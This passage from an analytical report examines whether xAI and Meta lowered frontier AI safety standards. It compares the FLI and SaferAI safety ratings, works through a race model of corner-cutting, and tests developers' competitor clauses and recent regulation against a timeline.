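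Stein-Perlman (2025) rated conduct more broadly on AI Lab Watch in July 2025 and got the opposite order, with Google DeepMind at 21%, Meta at 5% and xAI at 3%. FLI has placed Google DeepMind well above Meta in every edition.

### How independent the ratings are

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI published their ratings on the same day in July 2025, and both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?*, FLI's newsletter that month, described SaferAI's findings as similar to its own. This agreement is weaker confirmation than readers might assume, because SaferAI had supplied the analysis that FLI's reviewers used to grade frameworks, so the two ratings partly reflect the same work in that domain.

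In 2026 FLI still used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but FLI's own reviewers did all the scoring. The overlap affects one of the six domains. Averaging the other five leaves the five companies in this comparison in the same order, with Google DeepMind still far ahead of Meta, so FLI's ranking doesn't depend on SaferAI.

SaferAI also has ties to FLI and to companies it rates. Chow reported that most of its money came from the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI and was an early investor in Anthropic. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked it third of twelve, above Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI disclosed this work in the paper. None of this shows that the scores are biased, and SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score in 2025. But the four or five raters that reached the same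 conclusion are not independent of one another.

FLI also campaigns on the subject it grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that FLI has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Two of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur and David Krueger, founded organisations that work on AI risk. FLI says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

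These views certainly lower the grades. A panel of researchers who thought human extinction was far-fetched would not have failed six of the nine companies on existential safety. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for the time being, so a company that disagrees with that policy scores worse however carefully it tests its models.

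The effect on the companies' ranking is probably smaller. Leaving out existential safety would not change the order of the five. The reviewers also do not seem to reward a company just because its leader talks about the danger. Musk has warned about AI for years and supported a Californian safety bill, but the reviewers criticised the gap between what he says and what xAI does.

Comparisons between editions are less reliable than comparisons within one. The first index had 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, while the December 2025 edition had 35 and the 2026 edition had 37. The panel shrank from seven members to six and then grew again. FLI has kept most of the indicators since December 2025, so the last two editions are the easiest to compare, apart from the new indicators for incidents and military use. The change of method could partly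 explain the large improvement that four of the five companies made between December 2024 and July 2025.

### What the companies and the raters say

Google DeepMind told TIME in 2025 that the two ratings "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". This is true, especially of SaferAI's rating. SaferAI had stopped considering model reports and research papers because, it said, a company might no longer do what it described in an old paper, and large companies publish more. The complaint would be more convincing if Google DeepMind had said which efforts were missing and how many people worked on them.

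Mistral, the French developer that came last in 2026, told Axios that FLI's approach penalises companies that release their models' weights. It argued that open weights let customers choose their own safety controls and let independent researchers examine the model. The objection has some merit, because one of FLI's indicators covers whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining a model, and stopping them is very hard once they have the weights. But Mistral had also published no safety framework, and a company can write one even if it releases its weights.

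The same objection could soon apply to Meta. FLI gave it an F in 2024, when its main models were the downloadable Llamas. By the 2026 edition, its flagship was Muse Spark, which Meta ran on its own servers. Meta has since released the weights of Muse Spark Open, so its next grade will depend partly on how the reviewers judge that release.

Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that the index was "having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies and that more than half of them had answered the latest survey, after little interest at first. Participation had stalled by then, however, with five of eight companies answering in December 2025, according to Kulp, and five of nine in 2026.

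Meta's case supports Tegmark's view better than the totals do. Meta answered the survey, published a longer framework and received a higher grade, although new European and American laws were pushing it in the same direction. Stelling and colleagues warn that public grades may also encourage companies to make promises mainly to protect their reputation. A company that wanted a better grade at the lowest cost would publish documents and answer questionnaires before hiring safety researchers.

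## Did xAI and Meta lower the industry baseline

The industry baseline is the level of safety investment expected of a frontier developer. The claim that xAI and Meta lowered it may mean that the average or the minimum fell, or it may be a causal claim that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cut back because of xAI and Meta.

### Average, minimum and cause

Suppose three developers each have 1,000 employees, 4% of whom work on safety. If a fourth developer of the same size enters with 1%, the average share falls to 3.25% and the minimum to 1%, though none of them has cut safety staff. The industry's total safety staff rises from 120 to 130.

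Now suppose the three older developers cut their share to 3.5% because they see no reason to take on an expense their new rival avoids. The average drops to 2.875%. Of the total fall of 1.125 percentage points, 0.75 comes from including the newcomer's low share in the average and 0.375 from its influence on the other three. An outsider who knows only the averages before and after can't tell how much of the fall came from each.

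The minimum level of safety staffing among the five developers almost certainly fell when xAI arrived. xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the narrowest count of OpenAI's technical safety staff was 15. The average share of staff working on safety probably fell too. There is no headcount for Meta's safety staff, so its return to the frontier could have moved the average in either direction.

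The minimum also depends on who belongs to the industry. In the Future of Life Institute's latest index, DeepSeek and Mistral scored even lower than xAI, so the lowest score among all nine companies would have been just as low without it. (FLI kept DeepSeek in the index although the company had no model in the top ten when FLI made its selection.)

Weak safeguards at one developer can do harm even if no other developer lowers its own, because a person who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model that will give it, and will look for the least protected. The damage is larger if xAI and Meta also caused OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to cut back, because those three have the most safety staff to lose.

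### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the classic argument that extra competitors reduce safety, using a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI.

In their model, each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses its level of precaution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

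A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team values that at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. On the other side, the team has added to the risk of a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. That costs it ε/n, because its chance of winning was 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

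s = μ/(en)

or at full precaution if this formula gives more than 1.

When there are more teams, each gains as much from cutting a corner as before but is less likely to be the one that suffers for it. A team's chance of being the one whose carelessness matters is one in three with three teams and one in five with five.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a field that grows from three teams to five, with μ = 2 and e = 1. These values are invented, so only the direction of the change is meaningful.

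| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, three teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 50% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 53% | 67% |

Adding teams to the race can raise or lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the big risks, and having more teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. If capability matters much more than corner-cutting (a high μ), this effect can outweigh the added competitive pressure to cut corners. With e = 0.5, going from three teams to five raises the risk from 63% to 72% when μ = 1, but lowers it from 0.9% to 0.5% when μ = 6.

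When every team's capability is known, only the top two teams matter, separated by a capability gap Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can win by dropping its own to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The leader can deter its rival as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, so it chooses s = Δ/e. The leader therefore takes more precautions when its lead is larger.

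### How well the model fits these companies

In this version of the model, the pressure on the leader comes from the second team's capability, so a very careful rival would exert as much pressure as a careless one at the same distance. A company in fourth or fifth place has no effect on the leader, however few safety staff it has. This counts against the claim that xAI's thin safety staff dragged down the others.

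Meta could put more pressure on the leading developers than xAI, even though it has the better safety record of the two newcomers. In October 2026, Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by 2 points, and without Meta it would have led by 5. If index points measured capability in the model's sense, and if Anthropic had been taking less than full precautions with or without Meta, Meta's return would have reduced those precautions by 60%. That figure is only illustrative, because index points don't measure capability in that sense and the lead changes hands every few weeks.

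Other assumptions in the paper don't fit the AI industry well. The paper assumes that the race ends with one winner, but real developers release a model every few months and share the market. It counts only the winner's precautions, although any released model can do harm. It also assumes that precautions only slow a developer down. Some safety work improves the product, and a developer has no reason to cut that work when a rival gets closer.

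The model also simplifies by assuming the same enmity between all the teams. Musk took Altman to court, but there is nothing comparable between Google and Anthropic, in which Google is an investor. The formula for teams without information also can't describe a team that invests little in safety joining a group that invests a lot, because under it every team chooses the same level.

*Racing to the Precipice* also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every firm's payoff after a disaster is 0, whichever firm caused it. In the race described by *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that skip safety save its cost and develop faster, but they alone bear the risk of an accident. Grok's image scandal was closer to the second race, because regulators went after xAI and left its competitors alone. This gave the competitors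 a reason not to copy xAI. The shared-disaster assumption fits pandemics and loss of control much better than deepfakes.

### Newer models and an experiment

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes several recent models of the race. In one, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and splitting it among more firms shifts some of it towards speed. If that is right, xAI and Meta could reduce the industry's safety effort just by hiring, because an alignment researcher whom Meta puts to work on capabilities is no longer available to do safety work at any company. But new researchers join the field every year, so the pool of people isn't fixed, and many of the people xAI hired from its rivals were engineers who hadn't worked on safety.

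In another model, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms approach a danger threshold and share the damage if either crosses it. They race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to pace themselves. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. It is therefore unclear from theory whether more openness between xAI, Meta and the others would help.

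*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people in such a race choose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and offered a chance to catch up. Participants who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also took account of their opponent's earlier choices. The first result fits xAI, which started late and was in a hurry. The causal claim depends on the second, which predicts that a careful company will become less careful once a rival has cut corners. The experiment is evidence that the temptation exists, but weak evidence of how strongly companies respond to it, because people playing a game have no safety department, regulator or customers to lose.

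### Clauses about rivals

The strongest direct evidence that developers adjust to each other is in their safety frameworks. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this line.

OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

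This argument has some logic, because if a criminal can already get dangerous help from an unprotected model, one more may add little. But every developer can reason this way, and then the first careless release excuses all the others. A second unprotected model also matters if the first company later fixes its own. Like the leading developers, xAI has used this argument, excusing Grok 4.20's hacking skills by pointing to models that were at least as good.

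Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, went further and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had previously promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Version 3.4, published in July 2026, still has the appendix.

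According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's main justification for its new policy was a collective action problem. The total risk depends on what all frontier developers do. If Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Its other argument, which did not depend on rivals, was that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could force it into very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

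Anthropic's new policy allows it to consider how its risks and safeguards compare with competitors' when deciding whether to go ahead with a model. If this comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it, according to FLI's evidence. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement instead. Both conditions make it harder for a company to use a rival as an excuse unnoticed.

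A company can weaken a pause commitment without investing less in safety, and it can increase its safety staff while reducing their power to stop a release. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals from the safety roadmap that accompanies the new policy. It had launched a set of ambitious research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

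### What the FLI reviewers said

FLI found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. According to its summary, the reviewers thought this "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and Axios reported this as a judgement about the industry. The quotation looks like good evidence that low standards spread from company to company.

In the detailed findings, however, the sentence is a single reviewer's comment about Anthropic. The reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined everyone's frameworks. On that view, the damage started with Anthropic, the company with the best grades, rather than with xAI or Meta.

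Meta is one of the companies that weakened their pledges. Its new framework is dated 7 April 2026, six weeks after Anthropic's change. Meta may have followed Anthropic, or it may have been rewriting its policy for months. xAI is not on FLI's list of companies that weakened their pledges, but METR had found no promise to halt development in xAI's framework, so it apparently had no such pledge to weaken.

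None of the published reasons is specific to the newcomers. OpenAI's announcement doesn't name any rivals. The passages that FLI quotes from Anthropic's policy refer to "relevant competitors", and GovAI's summary refers to less responsible actors. xAI would fit this description, but so would DeepSeek, which has no published safety framework, or a future company.

### Testing the claim against dates

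If xAI and Meta caused the established developers to cut back, they must have become serious rivals before the cuts.

| Date | Change at an established developer | Position of xAI and Meta at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy leaves room to revise key commitments if others don't adopt similar ones | xAI had released no model; Meta had released Llama 2 |
| May 2024 | OpenAI closes its Superalignment team | Early versions of Grok; Llama 3 |
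| April 2025 | OpenAI publishes its clause about rivals | Grok 3 from February; Llama 4 from the same month |
| February 2026 | Anthropic gives up its unconditional pause commitment | Grok 4 and the image scandal; Muse Spark still to come |

The first row is strong evidence that xAI was not the origin of these clauses, because Anthropic was already allowing for uncooperative rivals two months before the first version of Grok appeared.

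OpenAI's team losses in 2024 have internal explanations, such as the shortage of computing power and the fight over Altman's dismissal. The people who left don't blame xAI or Meta in their published accounts.

The best evidence that xAI and Meta lowered the industry baseline comes from April 2025, when OpenAI wrote a clause about rivals like xAI, which had launched Grok 3 two months earlier without a model report. But DeepSeek had released R1 in January with its weights free to download, and that had alarmed the American companies far more. OpenAI could have been responding to either release, or preparing for rivals in general.

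By February 2026, xAI had given people plenty of reasons to call it irresponsible, but it posed little threat to Anthropic's lead. By Musk's own account, Grok was still behind in November. Meta had not yet released Muse Spark. Only OpenAI and Google were close enough to take the lead from Anthropic in February.

The rivalry among these three also began before xAI had a product. Google merged its two AI laboratories in April 2023, partly because of ChatGPT's success. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference and in the same week that Sutskever and Leike left. Three strong competitors are enough to produce the kind of pressure that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

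The causal claim would also be stronger if a company had used the clauses. OpenAI promised to publicly acknowledge any adjustment and is not known to have announced one, although xAI released Grok 4 without a model report less than three months after OpenAI added the clause. Google DeepMind's AGI safety group grew quickly while xAI was building its first models. It might have grown faster without new competitors, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

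The established developers have weakened some promises and cite competition as one reason. There is little evidence that xAI or Meta in particular caused this. The newcomers probably added to existing pressure, but nobody has measured how much.

### How newcomers can prevent a slowdown

Newcomers could keep safety from improving without causing any visible cuts. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has also said he would support a pause, but none of the companies offered to go first. FLI notes that every such proposal depends on several companies in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms that each could verify.

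Under conditions like these, each additional frontier developer also has to agree. If each had a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, three companies would reach an agreement 73% of the time and five companies 59% of the time. The real probabilities are unknown, and the companies' decisions are certainly not independent. But Zuckerberg's criticism of laboratories that hold models back suggests that Meta would be hard to persuade. A company that doesn't agree can block a joint pause even if it has an excellent safety team.

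### The criticism of July 2025

Some pressures push the minimum up instead, including criticism from peers. In July 2025, days after Grok had praised Hitler and xAI had launched Grok 4 without a model report, safety researchers at rival companies publicly criticized xAI. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was working at OpenAI, called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless". He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own release practices, but said that they at least tested their models and wrote down what they found.

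Both men worked for competitors, as Barak pointed out. Still, their criticism treated publishing model reports as a norm that xAI had broken, which suggests that xAI had not persuaded its rivals that the reports were unnecessary.

xAI published its report on Grok 4 in August. The criticism may have helped, though xAI also had an overdue framework to finish and European rules to think about. A year later, the report on Grok 4.5 was late by days rather than weeks.

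### Promises made in Seoul and Brussels

At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including all five developers in this comparison, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The commitments are voluntary, but they were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI and Meta both published their first frameworks that month. This raised the minimum level of published policy, even though xAI's framework was only a draft.

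Under the Seoul text, companies should also assign roles and responsibilities for safety and "sufficient resources" to carry them out. The text doesn't specify how much is sufficient or who would judge.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the binding duties of the EU's AI Act. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In summer 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Meta still has to comply with the act, but it must show its compliance in another way.

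The chapter that xAI signed comes closest to a staffing rule. A company must assign responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organisation, and at least one member of its management must support and monitor the work. The people responsible should get "appropriate human, financial and computational resources". That provision would have covered both the Superalignment team's complaint about chips and the size of xAI's team.

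xAI accepted this provision and Meta did not, even though Meta has two named teams, a much larger budget and more known safety staff. "Appropriate" is vague enough that xAI could claim three people were appropriate for a young company. A regulator could at least ask xAI to explain the number, which no journalist has got it to do.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, wrote into law part of what companies had promised in Seoul. Large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, and reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage.

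FLI matches New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 to the same requirements. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). SB 315 adds independent audits, which could matter a good deal for xAI and Meta because FLI found no auditing arrangement at either.

These laws raise the minimum for what companies must document. They apply to xAI as well as Anthropic, and a company can't avoid them by refusing to sign. None requires a minimum number or share of safety staff. The laws largely hold each company to its own written commitments, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. xAI's June 2026 framework, which dropped the previous version's numerical limits, would be easier to comply with.

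OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now covers its legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act, while the older Preparedness Framework remains its own approach, which may go beyond the law. Anthropic has a similar pair of documents. Separating legal duties from voluntary commitments could limit the effect of a careless rival, because a company may relax a voluntary safeguard when a competitor has none, but it can't use the competitor as an excuse for breaking the law. The separation also makes clearer which safety work is optional, and a company under pressure would cut that work first.

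### The White House accord and the planned standards body

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). All five developers in this comparison therefore accepted the same text, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

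The board committee would be a substantive change at Meta, where FLI's reviewers complained that the board had no power over releases. But a company can form a committee from existing directors and hire an auditor without employing any safety researchers.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the three adopt common standards, each has less reason to fear that the other two will gain by neglecting safety. Since the strongest rivalry has been among these three, that could do more for safety than bringing in xAI. It would do little to raise the industry minimum unless xAI and Meta join or large customers, such as banks and hospitals, start refusing models that don't meet the standard.

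| Measure | Who has accepted it or must obey it | Binding? | What it asks about staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | All five | No | "Sufficient resources" |
| EU code, safety chapter | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | No, but it supports a binding law | "Appropriate" people, money and computing power |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes | No minimum |
| White House accord | All five | No | No known minimum |
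| Planned standards body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far | No | Not known |

No measure in the table would require a developer to employ a particular number of safety staff, though audits may come closest in practice. An auditor might ask who ran an evaluation, who checked it and who could have stopped the release. Staff would have to answer those questions, and a company with two or three safety staff would struggle to do so for every model it releases in a year.
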